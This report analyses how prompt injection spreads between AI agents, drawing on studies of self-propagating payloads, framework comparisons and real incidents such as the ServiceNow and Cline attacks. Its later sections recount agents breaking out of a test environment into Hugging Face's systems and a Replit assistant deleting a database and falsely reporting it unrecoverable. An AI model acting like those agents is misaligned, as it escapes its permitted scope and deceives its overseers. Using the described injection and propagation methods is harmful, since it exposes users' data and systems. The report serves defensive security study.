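The attack starts with one poisoned document. It contains instructions for the assistant that reads it to remember a goal set by the attacker and to send every document the assistant later writes through the attacker's server. The goals range from a harmless preference for a soft drink to repeatedly running software the attacker chose. The server adds a copy of the instructions to each document, and the assistant saves the returned version. Another person's assistant may then open that version and store the same instructions.

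The researchers ran this on OpenClaw in 36 simulated workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people. They also ran three larger simulations with 30 people, starting with three poisoned documents and allowing more time for the attack to spread.

| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Assistants that also stored how to pass it on | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Assistants reached in groups of 30 |
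|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% | 90–100% |

Storing a goal does no harm yet, but 96 to 100% of the infected assistants also sent their users' documents to the attacker's server, whatever the goal was.

A shortage of poisoned documents limited the attack more than clean assistants' reluctance to follow them did. When a clean assistant read a poisoned document, it adopted the goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18 to 55% of the documents that clean assistants opened were poisoned, depending on the model.

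The researchers tuned the payload's wording for each model on separate practice groups, and GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs before they had a version that spread. A casual attacker would probably do worse than the study's figures suggest. The researchers stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 test jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of its runs had reached a second hop. This doesn't show that Grok is safe, since Luna's results had been similarly low at a comparable stage.

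### What slows an attack down

A payload weakens as agents reword it. In AgentWorm's chains of pasted text, an order that first appeared to come from a coordinator became a suggestion from a fellow agent, and the instructions about the settings file became vaguer. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also tests a version of its attack without the server, in which assistants have to reproduce the payload from memory. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this version fully infected 21% of assistants, and only 12% of runs reached a third hop. Most of the loss came from assistants leaving the payload out of the documents they wrote. The paper doesn't test this model with the server, so the gap between these results and the others can't be attributed entirely to the missing server.

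Attackers can avoid much of this decay by having agents pass on a short reference to a complete copy. The link and the package name in AgentWorm work this way, as does the server's address in the document attack. The shop's attacker could use the name of a conversion library the same way.

Blocking the tools that a payload needs to do harm can leave it able to spread. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the shell commands that their payloads needed, none of the payloads ran. But assistants still wrote the payload into their settings in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw edits files with a different tool. These assistants did no damage themselves but could infect others that had fewer restrictions. Running all the tools in a temporary container stopped the spread, because the change to the settings file disappeared with the container.

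Zha and Wang varied the permissions in one framework and found a similar split. An infected agent that couldn't send messages kept the payload but couldn't spread it, while one that couldn't write files could spread the payload but not keep it. Stopping both required removing both permissions, which left the agent unable to do its normal work.

Short-lived context slows the spread by giving agents fewer chances to pass the payload on. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents producing the harmful sentence after sixteen rounds from 78% to 54%. The infection still passed 90%, about five rounds later. Short-lived context does little when the payload remains in a document that people keep opening. In one of the 30-person simulations, one document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it, and it led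 directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections.

Spread also depends on whose documents people read. In those larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected no one else, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Checking the few most widely read documents could prevent a large share of infections, although it wouldn't help a group as small as the shop's.

Warnings may help against payloads that ask agents to spread them. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt through ordinary messages, and finds that they don't spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. Written rules were less effective for Zhang and colleagues, whose most specific set told assistants never to change their own settings because a message, page or package asked them to. It reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Neither warning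 covers the shop's repair step, which doesn't ask any agent to repeat it or to change its settings.

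## Is any framework or topology safer than another?

Published tests don't agree on a safest framework. Two studies that compare AutoGen with CrewAI rank them in opposite orders, and the safest topology changes with the task. Results differ partly because researchers can't test a framework on its own. They have to build a team of agents in it, so the result also depends on the model they choose, the tools they give the agents and how the agents pass messages.

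### AutoGen and CrewAI under the same attacks

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built the same student information service in AutoGen and in CrewAI. Each version had seven agents: an orchestrator and six specialists in matters such as course registration and student finances. The researchers tried 13 attacks on both versions with five models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Amazon's Nova Pro). They ran each combination once, for 130 trials in total.

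The AutoGen version rejected 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%), and the CrewAI version rejected 20 of 65 (30.8%). The difference is unlikely to be chance, because every attack that succeeded on AutoGen also succeeded on CrewAI with the same model, and another 14 succeeded only on CrewAI. But the size of the gap depended on the model. Grok 2 and Nova Pro accounted for ten of those 14 attacks, and Gemini and GPT-4o for one each.

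Nguyen and Husain explain their results by how the agents passed work on. They built the AutoGen version as a Swarm, so each agent received the complete history when it took over. In the CrewAI version, the orchestrator stayed in charge and gave the specialists subtasks, often in its own words. They argue that an agent with the whole conversation can recognise an attack that a summarised task would hide. They add that every hand-off in a Swarm gives a model another chance to refuse, and that CrewAI's orchestrator is a single point of failure.

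They didn't test these explanations separately, for example by giving the CrewAI specialists the full history. Their results also may not apply to an AutoGen round-robin or selector chat, where no agent has to decide to hand over the task.

The attacks also differed from the shop's because the user typed the malicious request in 12 of the 13. Seven attacks asked for details about the system, such as the agents' names and tools, and these accounted for nine of the 14 successes seen only on CrewAI. Only one attack hid instructions in outside content, a news item. It worked with one of the five models on AutoGen and two on CrewAI. The evidence that AutoGen is safer against attacks that arrive through a web page is therefore a difference of one trial.

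### Why refusal rates can mislead

Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as successful if an agent attempted the forbidden action, even if something else then blocked it, so CrewAI's refusal rate of 30.8% doesn't mean that the other 69.2% of attacks did what the attacker wanted. In two of the 45 successful attacks on CrewAI, Grok 2 made up the result, including the contents of a page at an internal address. Some of the refusals may have been luck, because they include cases in which agents passed a task around without making progress.

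*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested 300 attacks on three kinds of four-agent AutoGen team, using ten models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. It recorded refusals, failed attempts and successful attacks separately. When the malicious instruction was in outside content, agents rarely refused in any of the teams (3.6% of cases in Magentic-One, 3.6% in a round-robin chat and 2.2% in a Swarm). But the attack succeeded in 27.4% of cases in Magentic-One, 56.4% in the round-robin chat and 51.8% in the Swarm. In the remaining cases, the agents went along with the attack but didn't complete it.

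The three teams refused at similar rates, but attacks succeeded about twice as often against two of them. Magentic-One lost its advantage when the user typed the malicious instruction. That attack succeeded in 82% of cases against Magentic-One and 79% against the round-robin chat. The benchmark's attacker is stronger than the shop's in one respect, because the experimenters gave the agents an extra tool for the malicious action.

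Kavathekar and colleagues also ran seven of the models on CrewAI and found it safer than AutoGen, the reverse of Nguyen and Husain's ranking. When a central manager ran the CrewAI agents, the whole difference came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused far more often on CrewAI. On the study's safety score, where higher is better, the seven models averaged 37.1 in that setup and 31.1 with AutoGen's Magentic-One. Without Llama, the averages were 30.5 and 30.9. When the CrewAI agents worked in a fixed order, CrewAI still led by about five points without Llama.

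Neither ranking is a good reason to choose a framework. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had earlier run identical agents on both frameworks. Nguyen and Husain report that Unit 42 concluded most of the risks came from insecure design and vulnerable tools, regardless of the framework.

### Does reading the whole conversation help?

Nguyen and Husain's explanation conflicts with the usual advice to give each agent only the information it needs. Lee and Tiwari's results support that advice, since their self-copying prompt succeeded less often when agents saw only part of the message history.

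Both can be right, because the attacks started in different places. If the user is the attacker, the original request is the best evidence of what they want, and a summary can remove that evidence and leave only a harmless-looking order. If the attacker wrote a web page, the full history contains both the evidence and the payload.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) varied how much agents shared while keeping the agents and tasks the same. It adapted three sets of harmful tasks, covering browser use, coding and desktop computer use. In each case a malicious user asked for the harm directly. Four specialist agents worked either under a central orchestrator (a hub) or in a *mesh*, where agents pass work to one another without a coordinator. Agents either kept their own records (the private condition) or could read all the others' actions,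 observations and reasoning (the shared condition).

The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed.

| Task | Hub, private | Hub, shared | Mesh, private | Mesh, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (100 tasks) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Code (160 tasks) | 17.5 | 23.8 | 20.6 | 15.0 |
| Desktop (44 tasks) | 9.1 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 18.2 |

Showing agents the shared record helped only the mesh that wrote code. In the hub, refusals after the orchestrator had delegated the work stayed at 2% in the browser tasks and fell from 31.9% to 25.0% in the code tasks. This counts against Nguyen and Husain's explanation that specialists comply because they can't see enough, at least for GPT-4o in a hub. If that were the reason, the shared record should have made them refuse more often.

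The effect of sharing may depend on how readily a model recognises harm. In the browser hub, sharing raised completed harm from 35% to 45% with Llama 70B, an older open model, and lowered it from 3% to 1% with GPT-5.4. The drop with GPT-5.4 is only two tasks, but a model that is good at spotting attacks could plausibly benefit from more evidence.

The shop's case still needs an experiment that plants a false claim in a web page, uses a current model as the coder, and changes only whether the coder reads the page or a brief. Lee and Tiwari's test comes closest, but it used older models and a payload that had to copy itself.

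### The same weaknesses in four frameworks

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw by building the same weakness in each and testing whether the framework prevents the attack. All twelve experiments, labelled E1 to E12, used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Experiment | What the attacker tried | What happened |
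|---|---|---|
| E1, E2 | Get an agent to open a secret file, through the user's request (E1) or a document (E2) | Three wordings failed everywhere. A fourth presented the file as necessary for the task, and every system except AutoGen opened it. None revealed its contents. |
| E3 | Combine permitted tools to read and copy a secret | All four read the secret file. |
| E4 | Run injected shell commands | None ran. LangChain's agent tried to run them, but an approval step stopped it. |
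| E5 | Pass a decoded instruction to an agent with more privileges | Three systems created the attacker's file. LangChain created it under the wrong name. |
| E6 | Redirect a file link after the system had checked it | All four read a private file. |
| E7 | Request a file outside the permitted folder | Path checks or a sandbox stopped all four. |
| E8 | Pass a command for remote control from a planner to an executor | The command reached all four executors, where a filter blocked it. |
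| E9 | Put false claims into the conversation history | The systems repeated them in 66.9 to 92.8% of answers. |
| E10 | Put false records into long-term memory | The systems repeated them in 45.1 to 49.3% of answers. |
| E11 | Plant a request to another agent in a project summary | All four revealed a secret. With an added check, none did. |
| E12 | Forge a reviewer's approval | All four created the attacker's file. With an added check, none did. |

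E5 and E8 closely resemble the hand-offs in the shop. In E5, the first agent could only decode text, much as the researcher can only read and report. Its output went automatically to an agent that could create files, and that agent followed the instruction. Limiting the first agent's tools didn't prevent this, because the second agent could still create files. Lazer and colleagues didn't test a protected version.

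In E8, a planner that could only read a maintenance request wrote a free-form instruction for an executor with a simulated shell. The filter that protected the executor checked for commands that give an outsider remote control. A script that overwrites sales records would not match, so the filter would probably let it through.

E11 describes an attack with and without a check at the hand-off between agents. The attacker put text in a project summary that claimed an administrator's authority and asked for a protected file. The first agent turned this into a formal request. Without the check, the next agent read the file and put the secret in its report. In the protected version, the program first checked whether the requesting agent had the right to delegate that action. If not, the program removed the action and the file path from the request and didn't give the next agent the file-reading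 tool.

The protected version of E12 required a separate reviewer to produce a record naming the approved action, the file and the request, instead of accepting a message that claimed approval. A coordinator compared these details before anything ran. The owner's approval could work the same way in the shop if she approved a particular script and not just "the conversion".

Results differ more between frameworks in the memory experiments, but they don't give a clear ranking. OpenClaw had the lowest rate in E9, at 66.9%, but it answered only 61% of clean questions correctly, compared with 87 to 91% for the others, so some of its apparent resistance may be poorer answering in general. LangGraph and AutoGen had the highest rates, at 92.6% and 92.8%, even though both used a second step to review the first answer. The reviewer worked from the same poisoned conversation. In E10, all four systems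 retrieved a poisoned record equally often, and their results differ too little to separate them. They also got at least two thirds of clean questions wrong, which makes E10 a weak test of any of them.

Lazer and colleagues built the vulnerable configurations, so the 4-out-of-4 results in E11 and E12 show that a developer can build this weakness into any of the frameworks, but not that every system built with them has it. The protected results also depend partly on checks the researchers wrote. Lazer and colleagues decline to call any framework intrinsically safer.

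### Chains, hubs and meshes

The best-known evidence for hierarchy comes from research on agents' mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each team unreliable, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. They tested six systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams where all the agents talked to one another, and 23.7% in chains.

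This advantage probably wouldn't carry over to the shop, even though it has a hub. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a senior agent that sees several agents' answers to the same question and can notice that one is wrong. The shop's orchestrator has only one researcher, so it gets only one answer. The comparison also favoured the hierarchies because both hierarchical systems did all four kinds of task, while one of the two chains and one of the two flat teams did only code generation, the task in which faulty agents did the most damage.

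Two smaller findings matter more for the shop. Errors did more damage when they came from the agent that assigned the work than from the agent that did it. In a case Huang and colleagues describe, the systems detected a bug in some code but accepted the same code once it included a comment saying the bug was fixed. The attacker could put a similar comment in his repair script.

Hagag and colleagues compared how often different topologies complete harmful tasks, again with a malicious user. The table gives the percentage completed by a single agent and by four specialist agents in each topology.

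| Model and task | Single agent | Hub | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, browser | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, code | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o, desktop | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4, browser | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4, code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4, desktop | 11.4 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 6.8 |

With GPT-4o, the hub was the most dangerous arrangement for browser tasks and the least dangerous of the three teams for code. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the browser hub splits a harmful request into clicks and keystrokes that look harmless on their own, while each agent in the mesh sees the whole goal. In the code tasks, the chain ran from design to coding, review and testing, so a harmful request could reach the later agents looking like an ordinary specification.

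Even in the browser tasks, how a developer divides the tools can matter more than whether there is a central orchestrator. When a GPT-4o orchestrator had a single helper with all the browser tools, the system completed only 5% of the harmful tasks, fewer than an agent working alone. When the tools were divided between two specialists, it completed 38%.

GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all the browser and code attacks in every topology. It completed up to 11.4% of the harmful desktop tasks, which contradicts the paper's statement that it completed at most 3% of harmful tasks regardless of topology. There were only 44 desktop tasks, so the difference between 6.8% and 11.4% is two tasks.

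*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) also finds that central control is not inherently safer. On one set of harmful coding tasks, the attack success rate was 83.7% for the centralised system Magentic and 73% for a decentralised Swarm. Rates also varied among centralised systems, depending on how they planned and how much freedom they gave each agent.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the trade-off. A fixed workflow stops an agent from bringing in agents the developer didn't intend it to use, but automatically passes malicious input to the next step. Agents that choose their own route have no central point where a program can check what they are doing.

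### Framework, model, topology or application?

No study has varied each of the four factors while holding the others constant, so nobody knows how much of the risk each one causes. But some comparisons change mainly one factor.

Checks that developers write for a specific application had the clearest effect. In E11 and E12, adding such a check reduced successful attacks from four to none, while changing the framework made no difference. The checks were designed for the attacks they were tested against, so these results don't show how well a developer would do against an unfamiliar attack.

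The choice of model also made a large difference. With the same arrangement of agents in Hagag and colleagues' browser hub, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 1% of the harmful tasks and Qwen3-VL 37%. Malla and Siby likewise attributed most of the resistance in their CrewAI tests to the model. The difference between models may be smaller in the shop, where the request isn't openly harmful.

Topology can matter nearly as much for a susceptible model. GPT-4o's results in the browser tasks ranged from 7% in a mesh to 31% in a hub, but the topologies ranked differently in other tasks, so the shop's developer can't pick one that is safest for every task.

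The effect of the framework itself is the hardest to isolate. In Kavathekar and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o followed instructions in outside content 8% of the time in Magentic-One and 50% of the time in a round-robin chat, and both are AutoGen teams. That gap is about twice as large as the one Nguyen and Husain found between AutoGen and CrewAI. Triedman and colleagues' results also varied between AutoGen's orchestrators, although their samples were small. A framework's defaults still matter when a developer keeps them, since they can determine whether the coding agent reads the attacker's page. But knowing that a system was built with AutoGen or CrewAI is little help in judging its safety without also knowing its model, settings and checks.

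## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

No publicly confirmed criminal attack appears to have followed the whole route from a malicious web page, through an agent that reads it, to an agent that runs code. Researchers have demonstrated most of this route on systems that people use. In February 2026, an attacker published a poisoned software package, probably after gaining access through an AI agent, but the attack did not pass through a second agent.

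News reports often conflate four kinds of event. Demonstrations show that an attack route exists in a real system, although the researcher picks the conditions. Reported flaws are mistakes that developers have usually fixed, whether or not anyone exploited them. Attacks by real adversaries are evidence that someone found the method worth using. Failures in which no agent passed an instruction to another reveal little about how an attack spreads between agents.

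### Demonstrations on working systems

Researchers often break AI agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams did so within ten days in July 2026, with targets ranging from Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to an agent's stored memory. Demonstrations of attacks that pass through a second agent are much rarer. Only one of the thirty-six cases that Brodt and colleagues classified involved an attack of this kind.

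The demonstration whose agents most resemble the shop's comes from the security firm SplxAI. In *The AI Agents That Trust Too Much*, Gojsalic and Dumančić (2025) attacked LangManus, an open-source system built on LangGraph. Its agents are a coordinator that screens requests, a planner, a supervisor that assigns the steps, a researcher, a coder, a browser agent and a reporter that writes the final answer. They all read one shared record of the conversation. The planner ran on DeepSeek-R1 and the others on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

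In the first test, which was harmless, the researchers asked for a report on Gothic cathedrals and hid an instruction in the request. The planner wrote its plan in JSON and added fields that the format didn't include, and the program accepted them. The supervisor then skipped the researcher, coder and browser agents, and the reporter agent printed a paragraph about the Croatian coast that the researchers had supplied.

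In the second test, they first asked openly for a sensitive file, and the coordinator refused. They then put a script in the cathedral request and described it as a diagnostic, and the coordinator let the request through. The planner turned the diagnostic into an ordinary-looking step without copying the script, but the coder found the script in the shared record and ran it. The script leaked the contents of a file that typically holds passwords and access keys. The user received a normal report on cathedrals that didn't mention any of this.

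In the shop, the attacker's script had to survive two rewritings to reach the coder. In LangManus, the orchestrator's brief only had to mention the script, because the coder could look up the rest in the earlier conversation. When a coder has that access, the brief can look harmless to a reviewer and still lead the coder to the script.

However, the attackers typed their payload as the user. Gojsalic and Dumančić argue that a web result could carry it just as well, but they didn't test this. They also report single successful runs without a success rate.

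A demonstration on a commercial product involved an attacker more like the shop's. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni described an attack on Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software, which companies use to handle support tickets and other internal records. The attacker uses an ordinary account with few rights to write instructions into a record. When an employee with more rights asks an agent to process that record, the agent reads the instructions and calls a more powerful agent, which can copy restricted data, change records or send emails.

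Two default settings made this possible. ServiceNow put the agents in the same team and let them discover one another. The agents also acted with the permissions of the employee who started the task, so the attacker didn't need those permissions. Costello reported that the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection enabled. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and it updated its documentation.

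This is essentially the shop's case, except that the attacker needs an account on the system and the second agent changes business records instead of running code.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in September 2025 that agents can also compromise one another without exchanging messages. Many developers run two coding agents on the same computer, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and each loads its settings from files that the other can edit. In his demonstration, injected instructions lead one agent to change the other's settings. When the developer next starts the second agent, it runs what the attacker chose or works with fewer restrictions, and it can then loosen the first agent's settings in return. A vendor that stops its agent from editing its own settings has not fully protected them, because a competitor's agent may still be able to edit them.

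Some agent takeovers depend more on permissions than on text. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers with a single edit permission on Google's AI platform could create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. This is a serious problem for a company whose employee loses a password, but the shop's attacker starts without any such permission.

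### The flaws that Mohiuddin reported

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that malicious instructions could spread from agent to agent inside Google, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations. The underlying flaws are real, but the public record of the most serious one describes a narrower problem than the news outlets reported.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to call tools and data sources, and a program that offers tools this way is an *MCP server*. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found that some of these servers accept a web address from an agent and fetch it without checking where it leads, a flaw known as *server-side request forgery*. An outsider who can't reach a company's internal systems can get a server with access to send the request instead, which makes the server a confused deputy.

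*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organisations that Mohiuddin says have fixed this type of flaw: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin also says that five servers belonging to US federal agencies still have open findings.

Google's case is the best documented. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The toolbox cleaned its input but followed redirects without checking their destination. An attacker, or a malicious prompt that reached the agent, could supply a path that sent the toolbox to an internal address. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10. Its fix checks destinations against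 lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

The JPMorgan flaw was in a documentation search tool. One of the tool's two fetching functions checked addresses against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. A flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 was much less serious. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, on the French site Developpez, lists it as CVE-2026-97228 with a score of 2.7 and reports that Rapid7 fixed it in September.

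Developpez also claims that in every case an attacker could make one agent pass malicious instructions to others. The database entry for Google's flaw doesn't support this, because it describes one server and one unsafe request and mentions no second agent. A web page that took over the shop's researcher could exploit such a flaw if the researcher had access to the toolbox, but the attack would go directly from the researcher to an internal system, without involving the orchestrator or the coder.

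The claim about agents seems to come from Mohiuddin's wider argument. His preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) considers companies that use MCP for tools and a second protocol, such as Google's Agent2Agent, for messages between agents. He argues that each protocol's security model is designed as if the protocol operated alone, so an attacker can get in through one and exploit the trust between them to reach abilities available only through the other. In one of his scenarios, the attack moves from a tool to an agent that accepts delegated work, which is close to the shop's route.

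Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that this attack is a kind of prompt injection under a new name, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He seems right about the mechanism, since the attack begins when a model follows text it shouldn't. The fixes also partly support his view, because checking a request's destination is a standard defence much older than AI agents. The new name is useful mainly as a reminder that a check made under one protocol may not apply after a hand-off to another.

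Mohiuddin has better evidence that teams with no shared code keep making this mistake. He predicted in May that they would, and five unrelated organisations then confirmed or fixed the flaw. JPMorgan had adapted its tool from an Amazon project, but that project never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw didn't come from there. One likely reason teams repeat the mistake is that MCP's specification sets no binding security requirements, as he points out in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). But without knowing how many servers he examined, we can't tell from five cases how common the flaw is.

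### When a software flaw does the coder's job

All the attacks on the shop so far needed the coder to run something. An ordinary bug in the framework can let an attack work without that step, because the framework is itself a program with access to the machine.

The clearest example is in LangGraph's checkpoints, the saved copies of a run's state. LangGraph saves the state by converting it into a storable format, and resumes the run by converting the stored data back into Python objects. In versions of the `langgraph-checkpoint` library before 3.0, one of the storage formats let the data specify which object to build and how. An attacker who got crafted data into a checkpoint could make LangGraph run their code when it loaded the checkpoint. LangGraph normally used a different format, but it fell back to the vulnerable one when the normal one failed. Version 3.0 fixes the flaw, which is tracked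 as CVE-2025-64439.

To exploit this, the attacker has to get his content into the state as structured data. That could happen if a tool reads a table of settings from his page and stores it in a separate field. A false paragraph in the researcher's report wouldn't be enough, because LangGraph would load it as plain text. If the attack worked, his code would run inside the program that runs all three agents. Putting the coder in a container wouldn't help if that program was outside the container.

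LangChain had a related flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in its core library. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a special key, but two of its functions for saving data didn't neutralise that key when it appeared in someone else's data. LangChain could then load an attacker's data as one of its own objects. According to the maintainers' advisory, an attacker can use prompt injection to put such data in some fields of a model's response. The most direct danger was that an attacker could steal passwords and access keys from the program's environment. An attacker could run code only if further conditions were met.

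| Library | Identifier | Affected versions | Fixed in | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `langgraph-checkpoint` | CVE-2025-64439 | Before 3.0 | 3.0 | Code runs when the program loads a checkpoint |
| `langchain-core` | CVE-2025-68664 | Before 0.3.81, and 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 | Theft of secrets |

In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, which handles vulnerability reports for many software makers, published CVE-2026-2275, a flaw in CrewAI's tool for running code. The tool was supposed to run code in a Docker container, but if it couldn't reach Docker, it switched to a weaker sandbox inside Python, which code could escape. If Docker stopped, a coding agent that its developer believed was isolated could therefore run scripts with access to the whole machine. Under its January 2024 rule, AutoGen handled the same situation more safely by stopping with an error.

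Flaws can also let an attacker put text in a place that agents trust. Trend Micro found an SQL injection flaw in an MCP server that lets an attacker store a prompt in the server's database. An agent that later reads the database may treat the prompt as internal data and act on it by calling email or cloud tools. No patch is planned, so developers who use the code have to fix the flaw themselves.

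These advisories describe what an attacker could do, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used a malicious web page to do it. Updating the library completely fixes the known flaw, whereas there is no known complete fix for a model's tendency to follow injected text.

### The issue title and the poisoned package

The attack by real adversaries that comes closest to lateral movement between agents is the one on Cline, an AI coding assistant. *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) describes how it probably worked.

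Cline's developers used an AI agent running on Claude to sort the issues (problem reports) that the public posted on GitHub. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit this. An attacker writes an instruction into the title of an issue. The agent reads the title and runs a command that plants malicious content in a cache that Cline's automated release process also uses. At the next release, that content steals the token Cline uses to publish on npm, a public registry of software packages.

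Eight days later, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw on the computer of anyone who installed the update. Cline's developers published a clean version about eight hours later.

The attack did not pass through a second agent. The release process was conventional automation, which loaded the cache because its developers had configured it to. OpenClaw is itself an agent, but the attacker delivered it as the payload, and nothing in Schneider's account suggests that the first agent gave it instructions.

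It is also uncertain whether the thief used Khan's method. The official advisory confirms the stolen token and the unauthorised release, but not how the thief got the token. Schneider thinks the thief very likely got in through the injection. That is reasonable given the timing, but the opening of his article states it as fact.

The case still matters for the shop, because a stranger's text in a public comment box probably led to a malicious update on the computers of Cline's users, through systems that each worked as configured. But the agent that read that text could also run commands, as Auto-GPT could, so the attack didn't have to get past a division of roles like the shop's.

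Schneider calls this pattern "agent-mediated lateral movement", and the firm Orca Security calls it "AI Lateral Movement". Both terms cover any agent that links two otherwise separate systems, so an article with either phrase in its headline may describe an attack involving only one agent. In one demonstration Schneider cites, instructions in the labels of cloud machines misled an agent that repairs security problems.

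No attack through two agents has been confirmed, possibly because criminals don't need one. Stealing a publishing token is simpler and reaches more victims. Another possible reason is that victims don't recognise such attacks. Schneider argues that ordinary security monitoring would miss them, since the agent uses its own permissions at every step. If the shop's owner lost her records, she would probably conclude that the conversion had failed. To discover the attack, she would have to keep the logs and compare the coder's script with the page the researcher opened.

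### Attacks and failures without a hand-off

The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 affected many of the same developers but worked differently. LiteLLM is a software library that connects programs to language models, and frameworks including CrewAI use it. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which summarises an OWASP report, attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing token through a compromised security scanner and released two versions with a backdoor. The versions were available for about three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads.

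If the shop's developer had installed the update during those hours, the shop could have been compromised before its researcher agent opened a page. The malicious code arrived as part of the program, so the attack didn't require any agent to read, follow or pass on an instruction. Help Net Security attributes the theft to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. Even if that is correct, the bot was the attacker's own tool, not someone else's agent that the attacker had compromised.

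An attack that used a tool called postmark-mcp also worked without messages between agents. The tool's publisher released fifteen clean versions and then added a line of code that sent users' data to an outsider, so an agent leaked data by using the tool normally. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in use.

Some failures involved no attacker. In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that nobody could restore it. The damage resembles what the shop's owner would suffer, and the same limits on the assistant's permissions might have prevented both. But the incident shows what an agent with too much access can do by mistake, and it doesn't help estimate how often one agent can mislead another.

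The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is harder to classify, because messages between agents were central to it but no outsider had planted them. OpenAI was testing the agents when they broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laurmaa explains in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that hundreds of agents had left notes for one another in a shared software cache. One agent acknowledged that the break-in was outside its permitted scope but continued, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it".

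Laurmaa and his colleagues at the security firm Check Point then tested peer influence on one agent in a simulated finance team. The agent needed a file from a folder its instructions prohibited, and before each step it read updates that the researchers had scripted for ten teammates. When teammates argued for breaking the rule, violations fell from 33% of runs to between 9 and 17%. When the agent instead saw teammates reverse their position on the rule, violations rose from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight. The agent never named a teammate as a reason in more than 400 violations.

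The researchers had adjusted the task so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which makes the agent unusually easy to influence. Still, the results suggest that an agent urging others to misbehave may be the wrong warning sign to look for. In the shop, the coder could be more likely to run the repair script after seeing a log entry that another agent has already run it than after being told to run it.

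### How common are malicious pages?

The shop's attack also depends on the researcher opening a malicious page. The best-known figure on such pages comes from *AI threats in the wild*, which Google's security team published in April 2026. The team searched several editions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for typical injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to sort the results by purpose, and had people check them. The team found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

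This is a relative increase, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to encounter such a page. Much of what the team found was not malicious. Some page authors were playing pranks, some wanted to keep AI systems away from their pages, and others were trying to improve how AI systems presented their business. The malicious examples were mostly unsophisticated. The archive leaves out pages behind a login and much of social media, where an attacker might find it easier to post.

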